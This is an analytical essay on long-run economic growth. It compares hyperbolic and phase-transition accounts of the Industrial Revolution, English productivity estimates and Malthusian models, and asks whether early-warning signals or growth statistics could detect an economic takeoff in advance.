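Hanson's curve fits the visible waves in the data better than a single hyperbola can, but it needs more parameters. It also doesn't explain why its parts should grow at those speeds. Roodman objects that, taken literally, the curve implies that the beginnings of every economic revolution, including future ones, were already present two million years ago. Hanson extrapolated from the earlier steps to a new mode in which the economy would double within days or weeks. That figure is little more than a guess because it is based on so few past steps.

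### How much the early data can bear

Ron Nielsen draws the most extreme conclusion from hyperbolic curves, that there was no stagnation and no takeoff. If growth is hyperbolic, 1 divided by population falls in a straight line over time. In *Unified Growth Theory Contradicted by the Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Growth* (2016), Nielsen finds such a line in Maddison's figures for world population from AD 1000 to 1950, with no bend at the Industrial Revolution. If extended, the line reaches zero in 2056, when population would be infinite. Nielsen finds no bend in total output either, and infers that income per person can't have taken off.

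The inference is mistaken because a smooth change is still a change. The ratio of two smooth curves can stay nearly flat for centuries and then climb, and income per person did grow much faster after 1820. The fit is also less impressive than it looks. Nielsen acknowledges large gaps in Maddison's data before 1500, and the estimate for AD 1 is 75% away from the curve. Separate curves for the regions reach infinity at different dates, from 1965 for the former Soviet Union to 2135 for Asia. They can't all be exact if the world total is also a hyperbola, because the total would become infinite as soon as one region did.

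The researcher Ben Garfinkel examined the early data more closely and found little support for a long hyperbolic trend. He traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. The apparent acceleration is sensitive to such guesses. In Kremer's table, population grew an average of 0.04% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and 0.06% a year from then until 1500. If the true population in AD 1 was 1.5 times the estimate, growth slowed slightly instead.

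Garfinkel then fitted a growth rate proportional to p^b to data starting in 10,000 BC, adding later observations one at a time. The exponent b was not significantly above zero until the data reached about 1750. For data up to 1700, the confidence interval ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which is consistent with ordinary exponential growth but not with Kremer's simple rule. Giving more weight to longer periods made b significantly positive, but mainly because of the single observation for 10,000–5000 BC.

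A single jump in growth also makes b positive, so including the Industrial Revolution doesn't settle the matter. Garfinkel gives the example of no growth before 1700 and a steady 2% afterwards. In a regression on those numbers, growth would appear to rise with size, though it rose only once. He concludes that a one-off "phase transition" fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration.

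Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether b equals 1, although any b above 0 implies that growth reaches infinity in finite time. Garfinkel accepted this. The distinction matters because his interval for the years before 1700 includes moderate acceleration as well as none.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the population figures for AD 1 to 1500 are very unreliable, but argued that bad data are no more evidence against acceleration than for it. We therefore have to judge by which account was more plausible beforehand. He favors continuous acceleration with noise, because it has fewer parameters than three exponentials and because growth did keep accelerating after 1500, when the data are better. He suspects that people take the idea of separate revolutions seriously only because of the same kind of guesswork that Garfinkel rejects in the population figures.

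Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting several centuries need not look like a sum of exponentials. Crops from the Americas also increased population after 1500, so those centuries are a poor guide to the underlying trend. He did not think having fewer parameters should outweigh what is known about how these societies worked.

He set out this case in a later comment. Most prominent economic historians, including Mokyr and Allen, describe some kind of phase transition. China had roughly 30 times as many people as Britain and similarly advanced technology, but made hardly any technological progress while Britain industrialised. North and South Korea show that institutions can keep one country's growth far below another's for decades, so other obstacles might once have held back every country. Growth also had different sources before industry, and in China it came largely from new crops,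 reclaimed land and better markets. Farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants, which limited how much each person could use until coal removed the limit.

Christiano had already objected to lists of this kind. If many separate things drive growth, they should change at different times, and the total should accelerate smoothly. Anyone proposing a sudden transition has to explain why they all changed together. Garfinkel pointed to Allen's account, in which trade raised English wages, the combination of high wages and cheap coal encouraged labour-saving machines, and those machines led to organised research. This is a reasonable answer for England, though Garfinkel admits that such causal chains never fully satisfy him.

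Christiano replied that a delay of a few centuries is ordinary noise on this timescale, and that China would probably have industrialised not long after Europe. Garfinkel reported a near-consensus among historians that China was not on course to industrialise. Christiano's reply defends the hyperbolic account, but if 500 years is noise, the date of the Industrial Revolution can't confirm the account either.

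### What would follow, and what could decide it

On the hyperbolic view, growth normally accelerates, and the last half-century is an exception because rising income stopped producing more people. If something else, such as AI, made the supply of ideas grow with output again, acceleration would resume from today's high rate of growth. Its timing would also be less uncertain than in the past. Christiano estimates that noise in models like Roodman's makes dates uncertain by about one doubling time at the growth rate of the period, which meant centuries in AD 1000 but means decades now.

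The episodic view also allows for another acceleration. Garfinkel reasons that if growth has already jumped twice, the odds of at least one more jump are better than even, depending on one's starting assumptions. His argument doesn't predict when the jump would come, and steady growth in the meantime would not be evidence against it. If the Industrial Revolution was instead a single transition to a limited set of powerful technologies, growth should eventually slow as people use them up. Christiano's reading of the historical trends is "maybe, maybe not", which is still far from assuming the future will resemble the recent past.

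Better population figures for the years between 5000 BC and AD 1500 would help most in deciding between a hyperbola and a series of growth modes. A hyperbola requires the growth rate to rise with population over those millennia, once plagues and wars are averaged out, while a series of modes allows it to stay flat. Archaeologists estimate past populations from the number of remains they can date to each period. In the regional studies Garfinkel read, many populations grew in a short burst, which the researchers often linked to intensive farming, and then levelled off or declined. This pattern looks like a series of steps, but Christiano found that a smooth process with randomness added produces similar bursts. Garfinkel thinks there is about a one in three chance that these data can't distinguish the two accounts.

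Yearly productivity estimates for a single country, such as England, can show whether growth rose gradually over centuries or changed within a few generations, but not whether the same rule held for the whole world. A smooth rise in one country might still be a slow phase transition. Today, the most informative comparison is between total output and its fastest-growing parts. Under a hyperbola, growth in the total rises early, whereas under a new mode, a small sector grows much faster than everything else for a long time before growth in the total picks up.

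## How well the models fit the historical record

Every threshold model of the takeoff includes a long period in which living standards hardly changed. The models differ on how productivity behaved during that period and how it changed afterwards. England is a good place to test them because its wage and population records go back to the 13th century. In *When Did Growth Begin?* (2025), Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson used these records to estimate productivity from 1250 to 1870. They found no growth before 1600, growth of 2% a decade between 1600 and 1800, and 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860.

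### Why wages alone mislead

Plagues halved England's population between 1300 and 1450. Wages rose steeply after the Black Death and fell back as the population recovered. These swings came from changes in population, so using wages to measure productivity would wrongly suggest that England made great technical advances and later lost them.

Bouscasse and colleagues separate the two influences with the equation

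ln W = constant + ln A − s ln N

where W is the real daily wage, A is productivity, N is population and s measures how strongly a larger population lowers wages. To find s, they compare the 1340s with the 1360s, assuming that the Black Death caused nearly all the change between them. They skip the 1350s because a law of 1351 tried to hold wages at their pre-plague level. The result is 0.70, which means that halving the population raises wages by about 62% if productivity stays the same. With s in hand, they can calculate productivity from wages and population. In the 1630s both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, so productivity must have been about the same too.

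Causation also runs the other way, since better technology raises wages and higher wages increase the population. Bouscasse and colleagues therefore add a second equation, in which population growth depends on income in the previous decade and on random plagues, and estimate the two together. This also lets them estimate s from the whole period instead of from two decades around the Black Death, and the productivity estimates hardly change.

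The equation fits the plague centuries less well than this suggests. Real wages rose by 161% between the 1270s and the 1440s, far more than the 62% it predicts from a halved population. People working fewer days may account for much of the difference. In one series, days worked per worker fell by about a third, which implies that yearly income rose by only 70%. Fewer days made labour scarcer still, and with the same value of s, the falls in population and days worked would together raise the daily wage by about 120%. The main estimates assume that days worked never changed.

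### Two centuries of slow growth

For the years before 1600, the 95% range for productivity growth runs from −1% to 1% a decade. That includes the 0.4% a decade that Kremer's world population figures imply for 1200-1500, so the English data are consistent with both no growth and very slow growth. The English data also cover only technology that people used. Hansen and Prescott's idle factory, or the basic knowledge in O'Rourke and colleagues' model, could have improved for centuries without affecting these figures.

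The most likely date for the start of growth is 1600. In the simplest version of the calculation, the probability that growth began before 1640 is 60%, rising to 73% for before 1680. More elaborate versions favour 1600 more strongly. Bouscasse and colleagues set the second change in growth at 1810 to represent the Industrial Revolution, rather than estimating its date.

They also assumed that average growth changes only in steps. If it had instead risen a little every decade, their method would still have produced three phases. Growth may have risen this way within the middle phase, where the simplest version gives 3.2% a decade in 1600-1640, 4.2% in 1640-1680 and 4.5% in 1680-1810.

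Productivity that grows by 2% a decade takes 350 years to double. If England crossed a threshold around 1600, its economy remained close to stagnation for the next two centuries. That rules out a threshold followed by rapid change, but not one like that in Lagerlöf's simulation, where education rises only gradually from zero. Workers would hardly have noticed the difference, and real wages even fell slightly between 1730 and 1800. Friedrich Engels blamed this fall on capitalists keeping the gains, while Bouscasse and colleagues attribute it to population growth.

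The early date of the rise in productivity supports Galor and Weil's model in one respect. Male literacy did not rise during the Industrial Revolution, so schooling is unlikely to have triggered it. But English literacy rose a great deal in the 16th and 17th centuries, around the time productivity started to grow. People may have learned to read because printing made books much cheaper, though, and not because technology was changing faster, which is the cause in the model.

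### Land and coal

Output grew much faster in the Industrial Revolution than before, and Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the acceleration to the falling importance of land. They estimate that 1% more land would have raised output by 0.54% before 1760 but only 0.29% by 1860.

They infer the fall in production's need for land from rents. The labour force and capital stock grew very quickly after 1760. If production had needed land as much as before, competition for it would have driven rents up steeply, but they rose only modestly. The likely reason is coal. Before coal, nearly all energy required land, because draught animals needed pasture, workers needed food and firewood came from forests. England and Wales used more than ten times as much energy in 1850 as in 1700, and nearly all of the increase came from coal.

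If land's importance is held constant, estimated productivity growth rises from 3% a decade before the Industrial Revolution to 16% after it. If land's importance is allowed to fall, growth rises only from 2% to 5%. The estimates differ because England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. Had land remained as important as before, that should have pushed wages down sharply. Wages rose instead, so holding land's importance constant implies very fast productivity growth. Output accelerated just as much under either calculation, and Bouscasse and colleagues acknowledge that whether to count the replacement of pasture and forest by coal as productivity growth is partly an accounting choice.

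Of the models described so far, this result best fits Hansen and Prescott's, in which an economy escapes stagnation by moving to a technology that doesn't need land. It also makes the fall in fertility less important. Bouscasse and colleagues calculate how far wages would eventually rise if productivity grew by 6% a decade and population kept responding to income as before. Wages would quadruple if land were as important as it was before 1760, and rise 19-fold if it were only as important as in 1860. Either rise would take centuries, but the larger one would have been an escape from poverty even without the demographic transition.

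Hansen and Prescott's model does not explain the earlier acceleration around 1600, because the old technology improves at a constant rate and the new one contributes nothing until firms adopt it. But the switch away from land may have begun earlier than Bouscasse and colleagues assume. They keep land's importance constant until 1760 because they lack the capital data needed to estimate it. Yet in the energy figures they cite, coal's share of energy had already risen from 11% in 1560 to 50% in 1700. Some of what they count as productivity growth in the 17th century could therefore be the replacement of land by coal.

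The estimates also test Lagerlöf's version of Galor and Weil's model. His threshold is equivalent to total factor productivity growth of about 14% a decade. England reached that pace before 1870 only if land stayed as important as before, as Lagerlöf assumed. On the published figures, growth was below the threshold, so in his model English parents would still have had no reason to educate their children in 1870. This doesn't refute Galor and Weil's general argument, because the threshold could be lower than Lagerlöf's numbers imply.

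### How the estimates changed

Bouscasse and colleagues revised their estimates considerably before publication:

| Version | Growth after 1600 | Growth in the Industrial Revolution | Productivity in 1850 as a multiple of 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 4% a decade (1600-1810) | 18% a decade (after 1810) | 5.4 |
| March 2023 | 3% a decade (1600-1760) | 6% a decade (1770-1860) | 2.3 |
| September 2024, published 2025 | 2% a decade (1600-1800) | 5% a decade (1810-1860) | 2.0 |

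The largest change came in 2023, when Bouscasse and colleagues first allowed the importance of land to decline. The later change seems to come mainly from how working days are treated. The 2023 version accounts for people working more days a year over time, while the published estimates assume a constant number. When the final version allows the number to vary, it again gives 3% and 6%.

In all three versions, productivity did not grow before 1600 but did afterwards. The versions differ on how much growth rose during the Industrial Revolution. In 2021, Bouscasse and colleagues argued that the jump in growth contradicted gradual accounts such as Kremer's and Galor and Weil's. The later versions leave this argument out, and a rise from 2% to 5% a decade would support it much less than a rise from 4% to 18%. Even with six centuries of data and full knowledge of what followed, the same researchers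 have used much the same records to estimate both that growth more than doubled and that it more than quadrupled.

Other economists disagree even more. Gregory Clark's estimates imply that English productivity was no higher in the mid-19th century than in the 15th, but Robert Allen found that productivity in farming alone was 162% higher in 1850 than in 1500. Clark calculated productivity from wages, rents and returns on capital, and remarked that the swings in his series were inexplicable unless they were measurement error. Some of them were. Bouscasse and colleagues report that a mistake in his 2010 series creates a false drop of about 22% between the 1540s and the 1550s. Clark corrected the mistake in 2016. The rest of the disagreement comes from differences in data and method.

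### How strongly population responded

All the Malthusian models require population to grow when incomes rise, but in England this response was weak. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a doubling of income added 3 to 6 percentage points to population growth per decade. The uncertainty range for their main estimate includes zero.

In the models, population responds much more strongly to income. Hansen and Prescott have population doubling every 35 years, or growing by 22% a decade, once living standards are twice the Malthusian level. In Lagerlöf's simulation, a 10% rise in potential income is enough for population to grow by 50% in a 20-year generation. For the same rise, even the higher of the English estimates implies growth of less than 2%. Living standards in these models therefore return to their old level far too quickly.

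Crafts and Mills (2009), in *From Malthus to Solow*, had already found that the Malthusian mechanism was weak when they estimated it on English data from 1540 onwards. According to Ashraf and Galor, Crafts and Mills's results do support the mechanism, since higher incomes raised fertility and lowered mortality. But the effect was so small that population would take 431 years to recover half of a loss. On that estimate, England would have been only half recovered from the Black Death in 1779. Ronald Lee and Michael Anderson get 107 years in a similar study, and Bouscasse and colleagues get 116 or 354 years, depending on whether the number of days worked varies.

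Crafts and Mills could not have dated the start of growth, because their data begin only 60 years before 1600. Their model also leaves out capital and holds the importance of land constant. But the slow recovery does not depend on those choices, since Bouscasse and colleagues also find it in a model that includes capital and lets the importance of land change.

If the pull back to its usual living standard is this weak, a Malthusian society can stay well above that standard for centuries. Bouscasse and colleagues calculate that productivity growth of just 3% a decade would eventually double wages even under pre-industrial conditions. This could explain golden ages such as those of Song China and the Dutch Republic, which historians have often cited as evidence against Malthus. It also means that a long rise in income was not by itself a sign that stagnation was ending.

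Over thousands of years, population growth can keep incomes low even if it pulls them down only weakly. Ashraf and Galor study this timescale by comparing countries by the date when farming began there. For the year 1500, they have population densities for 147 countries but incomes for only 31. In those 31, a 1% longer history of farming went with 1.34% higher density and 0.16% higher income. Land that was 1% more productive went with 0.58% higher density and 0.04% higher income.

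Some other advantage might have led a region both to start farming early and to become populous. To rule this out, Ashraf and Galor used the number of wild plants and animals suitable for domestication in each region in prehistory. These species influenced when farming began but should have had no other effect on density thousands of years later. Measured this way, the effect of early farming on density was larger, at about 2.1%. Ashraf and Galor had too few observations to do the same for income. But they found that places whose technology improved most between 1000 BC and AD 1 became more densely populated over the next thousand years, with little change in income.

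The income estimate of 0.16% is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.14, so the true figure could be above 0.4%. A society that had farmed for twice as long as another could then have been a third richer. Maddison's income figures might also reflect a Malthusian view of the past, if he used one to fill gaps. He denied this, and Ashraf and Galor's results held up in checks designed to address the problem. Even if the results are right, Ashraf and Galor note that the models of Kremer, Galor and Weil, and Hansen and Prescott all make the same prediction about the centuries before the takeoff, so the results can't help to choose between these theories.

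### Hansen and Prescott's model with English data

Hansen, Ohanian and Ozturk (2020), in *Dynamic General Equilibrium Modeling of Long and Short-Run Historical Events*, ran Hansen and Prescott's model on Clark's 2010 data for 1245-1845. They used Clark's productivity series for the old, land-using technology and added plagues that cut each new generation by 20% from 1295 to 1445.

The model follows the ups and downs of income per person well. Some of this agreement is automatic, since Clark calculated productivity from wages, rents and returns on capital, and these payments also make up national income. Population is a harder test. The model matches the decline up to 1445, but England's real population then recovered faster than the model's, and the gap widened after 1750. Plagues continued into the 17th century, but when Hansen and colleagues extended the model's plagues to 1620, its population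 fell to as little as a third of the real one. They conclude that something besides plagues and Malthusian forces affected population between 1550 and 1750.

In Clark's data, productivity peaked in the 15th century and then declined. Hansen and colleagues' main conclusion is that the Industrial Revolution came when it did because 300 years of stagnation in the old technology gave factories time to catch up. But when they replaced the decline with slow, steady growth, the switch to factories still came in 1745, because population growth pushed wages back down.

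They add that this holds only if the old technology did not improve much shortly before 1745. Bouscasse and colleagues' estimate of 2% growth a decade suggests that it did, since this is about seven times the rate in that experiment. If the old technology improved at 2% a decade, then under Hansen and colleagues' assumptions about population, wages would eventually be about 30% higher and factories would have to be at least a fifth more productive to break even.

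However, Hansen and colleagues openly say that they chose the date of 1745, so the model didn't predict it. Nobody can measure the productivity of factories that don't exist, so the researchers picked a value that makes factories profitable for the first time in that year. The simulation can show how plagues and farm productivity affect the economy around that date, but it can't explain why the date was 1745 rather than 1645.

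### One event and many parameters

The same problem affects other models of the takeoff. Lagerlöf chose the initial population, O'Rourke and colleagues chose the initial stock of knowledge, and Jones chose the share of output that went to inventors. Each choice affects when growth begins, and no one has measured any of these quantities. In Hansen and Prescott's model, if factory productivity grows by 1% a year, doubling its starting value makes the Industrial Revolution start 70 years earlier. A model with such a parameter can match any date, so matching the actual date is not evidence for the model.

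Facts that nobody used to fit a model can still support it. Examples are the temporary rise in population growth in Lagerlöf's simulation and the years between 1700 and 1950 in Desmet and Parente's. These tests are weak, because economists already knew the history when they built the models and several different models pass.

Defenders can reply that the takeoff happened more than once. The United Kingdom started to leave farming first, then the United States, and India last, according to Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke's dates. A model that explained this order would fit several events instead of one. But these events are not independent, because later countries could import machines and methods from earlier ones. The reply also fails if each country gets its own value for an unmeasured barrier to industry, because a model with one free parameter per country can match every date.

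A convincing test would set the parameters from conditions measurable before each takeoff, such as land per person, wages, literacy and the price of coal. The model would then have to predict which countries took off first and roughly how many years apart, including countries not used to build it. Ashraf and Galor's study shows that measured differences between countries can be used in this way, though they applied the method to stagnation, not to its end.

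## What data from before a threshold can reveal

Historians who test these models know that a takeoff followed, but people living before it had only pre-takeoff data, meaning whatever could be measured before the growth rate changed. An observer with such data might try to forecast when the economy will reach a threshold. That is a different task from noticing that the economy has just crossed one, or confirming from growth figures that growth is lastingly higher, and the three can differ greatly in difficulty. For example, nobody can say in June who will catch flu in January, but a thermometer shows a fever within minutes, and a laboratory can confirm the virus a day or two later.

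### One observer in three economies

In Galor and Weil's model, population grows a little faster each century before the threshold while income stays flat. An observer who knows the production function can therefore work out how fast technology is improving and see that the threshold is getting closer. But the population data don't reveal ĝ, the rate of progress at which parents start to educate their children. Suppose progress has risen from 2.5% to 3.5% per generation over ten generations, and the trend continues. The data fit equally well with a ĝ of 4%, which puts the threshold five generations (125 years) away, and a ĝ of 10%, which puts it 65 generations (more than 1,600 years) away.

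Data on schooling would be a better guide than population growth, because they measure the distance to the threshold. Even where ordinary parents see no point in education, a few children go to school for other reasons, such as training for the Church. Their later earnings indicate how much a little education raises a person's skill. With Lagerlöf's numbers, that gain is at first only about a quarter of what would persuade ordinary parents, and an observer could watch the gap close. The comparison would be rough, because children who train for the Church may be unusually able.

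In Hansen and Prescott's model, output, wages and rents depend only on farming until the first factory opens, so the observer can't predict the switch by extrapolating them. The observer would have to ask engineers how many workers and machines a factory would need, and work out the cost at current wages. A fairly rough estimate would be enough, unlike in Peretto's model. If factory productivity grows by 1% a year, an error of 10% in its level shifts the date of the switch by only about ten years.

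Land prices are the one possible exception, because they might fall relative to output shortly before the switch, but the record is too short to test this. The necessary census figures begin in 1870, only five years before the date that Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke calculate for the American switch. In the American data that Hansen and Prescott cite, farmland was worth 88% of a year's GDP in 1870, 78% in 1900, 37% in 1929 and 9% in 1990. Even after the switch, then, the value of land fell slowly relative to GDP for a generation.

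If growth is hyperbolic, there is no threshold to locate, and the time remaining can be calculated from the growth rate. But noise makes that estimate unreliable. For example, a plague that halves the population doubles the time left. By Garfinkel's test, noise could have hidden the acceleration until about 1750.

| Account | What ordinary statistics show beforehand | What a forecast still lacks | Most useful extra measurement |
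|---|---|---|---|
| Galor and Weil | Faster population growth, with flat income | The rate of progress at which schooling becomes worthwhile | The return to schooling, compared with its cost |
| Hansen and Prescott | Nothing about factories, except perhaps a late fall in land prices | The productivity of the unused technology | An engineer's estimate of what factory production would cost |
| Hyperbolic growth | Growth that rises with the size of the economy | A way to separate the trend from plagues, wars and errors in the data | Better population figures for the distant past |

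### Slower recovery as a warning sign

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for a warning sign that works even if nobody knows where the threshold is. The main candidate is critical slowing down. As some systems near a threshold, they recover more and more slowly from small shocks, much as a nudged marble takes longer to roll back to the bottom of a dent when the dent gets shallower.

The simplest example is the equation

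dx/dt = μ + x²

where x is the state of the system and μ is a condition that changes slowly, such as the amount of fishing in a lake. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, use the same equation with the sign of x² reversed. As long as μ is negative, x has a stable value at −√(−μ) and a tipping point at +√(−μ). The two meet when μ reaches zero. Above zero neither exists, and x rises without limit.

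To find the speed of recovery, let d be a small deviation from the stable value. Substituting x = −√(−μ) + d into the equation gives

dd/dt = −2√(−μ) d + d²

If d is small, d² is negligible, so the deviation shrinks at the rate 2√(−μ). If random shocks of constant size keep disturbing the system, the correlation between two observations one unit of time apart is e^(−2√(−μ)), and the variance of x is inversely proportional to the rate.

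| μ | Recovery rate | Time for half of a shock to fade | Correlation between successive observations | Variance, compared with μ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 1.41 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 1.4 |
| −0.25 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 2 |
| −0.1 | 0.63 | 1.1 | 0.53 | 3.2 |
| −0.01 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.82 | 10 |

Most of the change comes late. When μ has covered half the distance to zero, the correlation has risen only from 0.14 to 0.24. A correlation estimated from 100 observations has a standard error of about 0.1, so the observer could easily miss this increase.

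Warning signs of an approaching threshold have appeared in controlled experiments. In *Early warning signals*, Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) credit a 2009 work by Marten Scheffer and colleagues with identifying patterns that may precede sudden changes in many kinds of system, and they describe laboratory tests. Yeast populations fluctuated more, and their successive values became more alike, as researchers brought them close to the density at which they collapse. Cyanobacteria recovered more slowly from disturbances as they approached a similar threshold.

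*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* describes a 2011 whole-lake experiment in which researchers added top predators over three years until the food web changed, and monitored an adjacent lake for comparison. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the change was complete. But the food web was already reorganising when they appeared, so the experiment is better evidence that people can notice a transition early than that they can forecast it.

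Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues (2008), in *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change*, found rising correlation before eight abrupt climate shifts in the Earth's past. According to *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026), researchers have since used slowing down to argue that the Greenland ice sheet and the Atlantic overturning circulation are approaching thresholds. The same paper lists known failures: some shifts come without detectable warning, some warnings precede only mild changes, and random disturbances whose pattern changes over time can look like slowing down.

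### False alarms and missed shifts

Boettiger and Hastings measured how often rising variance misleads under favourable conditions. They used data from a simulated population heading for collapse, a laboratory population of water fleas and an ice-core record of a past glaciation. They fitted two models to each dataset, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching a threshold, and generated 500 artificial series from each model. When they set the alarm to catch 90% of the systems approaching a threshold, it went off falsely in 49% of the stable systems for the simulated population, 81% for the water fleas and 93% for the ice core.

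A method that fits the threshold equation directly had false-alarm rates of 55%, 35% and zero. The zero was for the ice core, which has 121 observations, compared with 40 for the simulation and 16 for the water fleas. The result is impressive, but the artificial series came from the same equations that the method is designed to detect. An economist would first have to know that the economy follows such an equation, and the rival theories of the takeoff differ on whether it does.

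Whether such error rates are tolerable depends on how the warning will be used. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) points out that if a precaution had no downsides, people could take it without waiting for a warning. When a precaution has serious downsides, false alarms matter as well as missed events. The value of a warning also depends on how much people can still do in the time it leaves.

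Tests on historical collapses make rising variance and correlation look like more reliable warnings than they are. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated a population in a constant environment. Its stability never changed, but a run of bad luck could push it below the density it needed to survive. They examined 266 simulated populations just before they collapsed this way. Variance and correlation tended to rise, though no threshold was approaching. To collapse by chance, a population must take several steps in the same direction in quick succession, which looks like the slowing down expected near a threshold. Someone who studies only collapses will therefore find apparent warnings that had no predictive value.

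Records of economic takeoffs carry the same risk. One reason economists have studied England's wages and population so closely is that a takeoff followed. An unusual pattern in the English records from before 1800 would be a useful warning only if it were absent from places and periods where no takeoff followed.

Some shifts give no warning. Boettiger and colleagues describe a 2010 model by Alan Hastings and Derin Wysham in which three species in a food chain move between six patches of habitat. Their numbers fluctuate chaotically, but all three survive until a small increase in environmental randomness wipes out the top predator. Neither the variance nor the skewness of any species' numbers changes beforehand. UC Davis' *Climate systems can 'tip' without warning, ecologist says* presented the finding as bad news for scientists looking for signs of climate tipping points.

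Variance and correlation can also rise when there is no threshold. In another model that Boettiger and colleagues discuss, both rise while a prey population declines smoothly as predators eat more. So if an economist found slowing down in pre-industrial records, it would not rule out the view that growth accelerated without a threshold.

Recent work adds that one must watch the right variable. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) explains that correlation can serve as a warning only if the chosen series strongly reflects the pattern of variation that is losing stability. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) finds that in systems with several interacting variables, the usual signs may appear only very close to the threshold.

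A study of honeybees shows that warning signs predicted by a model can be of little use in practice. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) first established that models of bee colonies have a threshold at which slowing down should occur. In their simulations, the signs became statistically significant with 10,000 days of data, or more than 27 years, which is longer than any beekeeper's records would cover. In temperature records from real hives, trends that resembled slowing down barely separated colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A fall in average temperature separated them slightly better, but still not well.

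### Why schooling gives no such warning

Galor and Weil's model does not show critical slowing down, even though it has a vanishing equilibrium. The earlier numerical example shows why. In that example, an uneducated population improves technology by a% per generation, education e adds 2e to this, and parents educate their children only if progress exceeds 4%.

Suppose a is 3.5 and a religious movement gives one generation an education of 0.04. Progress rises to 3.58%, which is still below 4%, so the next generation gets no education. If a is 3.9, much closer to the threshold, the same shock raises progress to 3.98%, and the next generation again gets none. Education can't fall below zero, and parents don't respond at all until progress passes 4%, so there is no gradual recovery that could slow down near the threshold.

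In the equation dx/dt = μ + x², the recovery rate and the distance from the stable value to the tipping point are both 2√(−μ), so measuring one reveals the other. In the schooling example, the distance is the education needed to escape, which falls from 0.29 when a is 3.5 to 0.05 when a is 3.9, while the recovery rate stays the same. An observer could measure the distance only by educating a generation enough to risk starting the takeoff.

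The observer would not learn much from failed attempts either. When a is 3.5, a burst of invention that adds 0.55 points to progress for one generation leads parents to provide an education of 0.22. This is below the tipping level, so the education disappears. When a is 3.9, only a burst between 0.100 and 0.103 points produces a false start. A smaller burst has no effect on schooling, and a larger one ends the stagnation.

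Wages and population return to normal gradually after a shock such as a plague, at a speed that depends on how strongly births and deaths respond to income. Galor and Weil show that, for a given population, the paths of education and technological progress do not depend on land per worker. The Malthusian recovery therefore need not slow as the threshold for schooling approaches. England's slow recovery from population losses was a feature of the Malthusian economy, not a sign that it was about to end.

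The complete absence of slowing down depends on assuming that all families are alike. If some already educate their children, as in Galor and Moav's model, average schooling has no hard floor, and shocks to it might fade more slowly near a threshold. But each observation would then be a generation, so collecting twenty would take 500 years, and that is still too few to estimate a correlation well.

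Hansen and Prescott's farming economy gives no warning of this kind either, since it doesn't lose stability before the switch.

### How long it takes to confirm faster growth

Confirming a takeoff is a statistical problem that doesn't depend on the cause. Growth varies from year to year because of harvests, wars and recessions. If σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth, average growth over N years has a standard error of σ/√N. To be significant at the usual 5% level, the measured change must be at least 1.96 standard errors. To pass that test four times out of five, the true change, Δ, must be larger by another 0.84 standard errors. So Δ must equal 2.8 σ/√N, which gives

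N = 7.84 σ² / Δ²

The wait rises with the square of the noise and falls with the square of the change:

| Rise in growth (percentage points a year) | Years needed if σ = 1 | Years needed if σ = 2 | Years needed if σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 87 | 348 | 1,394 |
| 0.5 | 31 | 125 | 502 |
| 1 | 8 | 31 | 125 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 31 |

The standard deviation (σ) of annual growth in the United States since the Second World War is roughly 2 percentage points. With that much noise, a takeoff that adds 2 points to growth becomes clear in about eight years, while one that adds 0.3 points takes about 350 years. A slow takeoff can therefore be over long before anyone can prove from growth figures that it happened.

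These waits apply only if the observer knows the old growth rate exactly. Someone who must estimate it from M years of earlier records has to wait N × M/(M − N) years, where N is the wait in the table. With a century of records and a σ of 2, confirming a rise of 1 point takes 46 years instead of 31. With 300 years of records, no wait is long enough to confirm a rise of 0.3 points, because the estimate of the old rate is too uncertain.

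The formula also assumes that years are independent. If good years tend to follow good years, with a correlation of 0.3 between one year and the next that decays geometrically over longer gaps, the wait is nearly twice as long. If bad harvests tend to be followed by a rebound, with a correlation of −0.3, the wait is about half as long. Repeating the test every year until it succeeds also raises the false alarm rate above the 5% that the test allows for.

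Gradual acceleration is harder to confirm than a sudden jump of the same size. Suppose growth is hyperbolic and has reached 1% a year, so that the formula gives infinity in 100 years. If annual growth varies around this trend with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, an observer who compares average growth after that point with 1% needs 68 years of data for an 80% chance of detecting the acceleration. By then growth has reached 3.1% a year, and 32 years remain. A test that gives more weight to recent years needs about six fewer years of data.

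Records of schools, occupations or particular industries can show much sooner than total output that an economy has crossed a threshold, provided the observer knows which records matter. In the schooling example, education rises from zero to 0.32 in the first generation after *a* reaches 4.1, which a count of pupils would show. Technological progress rises from 4.1% to 8.2% per generation, but this adds only about 0.15 percentage points to the yearly rate. Confirming that increase would take some 1,300 years, even with a direct yearly measure of technology and a σ of 2. Similarly, the first factories in Hansen and Prescott's model are visible as soon as they open. However, a new school or factory might lead nowhere, so noticing one is weaker evidence of a lasting change.

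### What Smith, Malthus and Ricardo could see

Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, Malthus published his essay on population in 1798, and David Ricardo published his *Principles of Political Economy* in 1817. English productivity had been growing since about 1600, and the Industrial Revolution was under way for most of those four decades. All three were among the most careful observers of the economy in their time, but none of them expected living standards to keep rising indefinitely.

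Their data were poor, even on population growth, the variable that an observer in Galor and Weil's model would watch. Galor and Weil note that Smith called "the increase in the number of its inhabitants" the most decisive mark of a country's prosperity. But Britain held no census until 1801. In 1780 the philosopher Richard Price argued that England's population had fallen since 1688, although it had grown.

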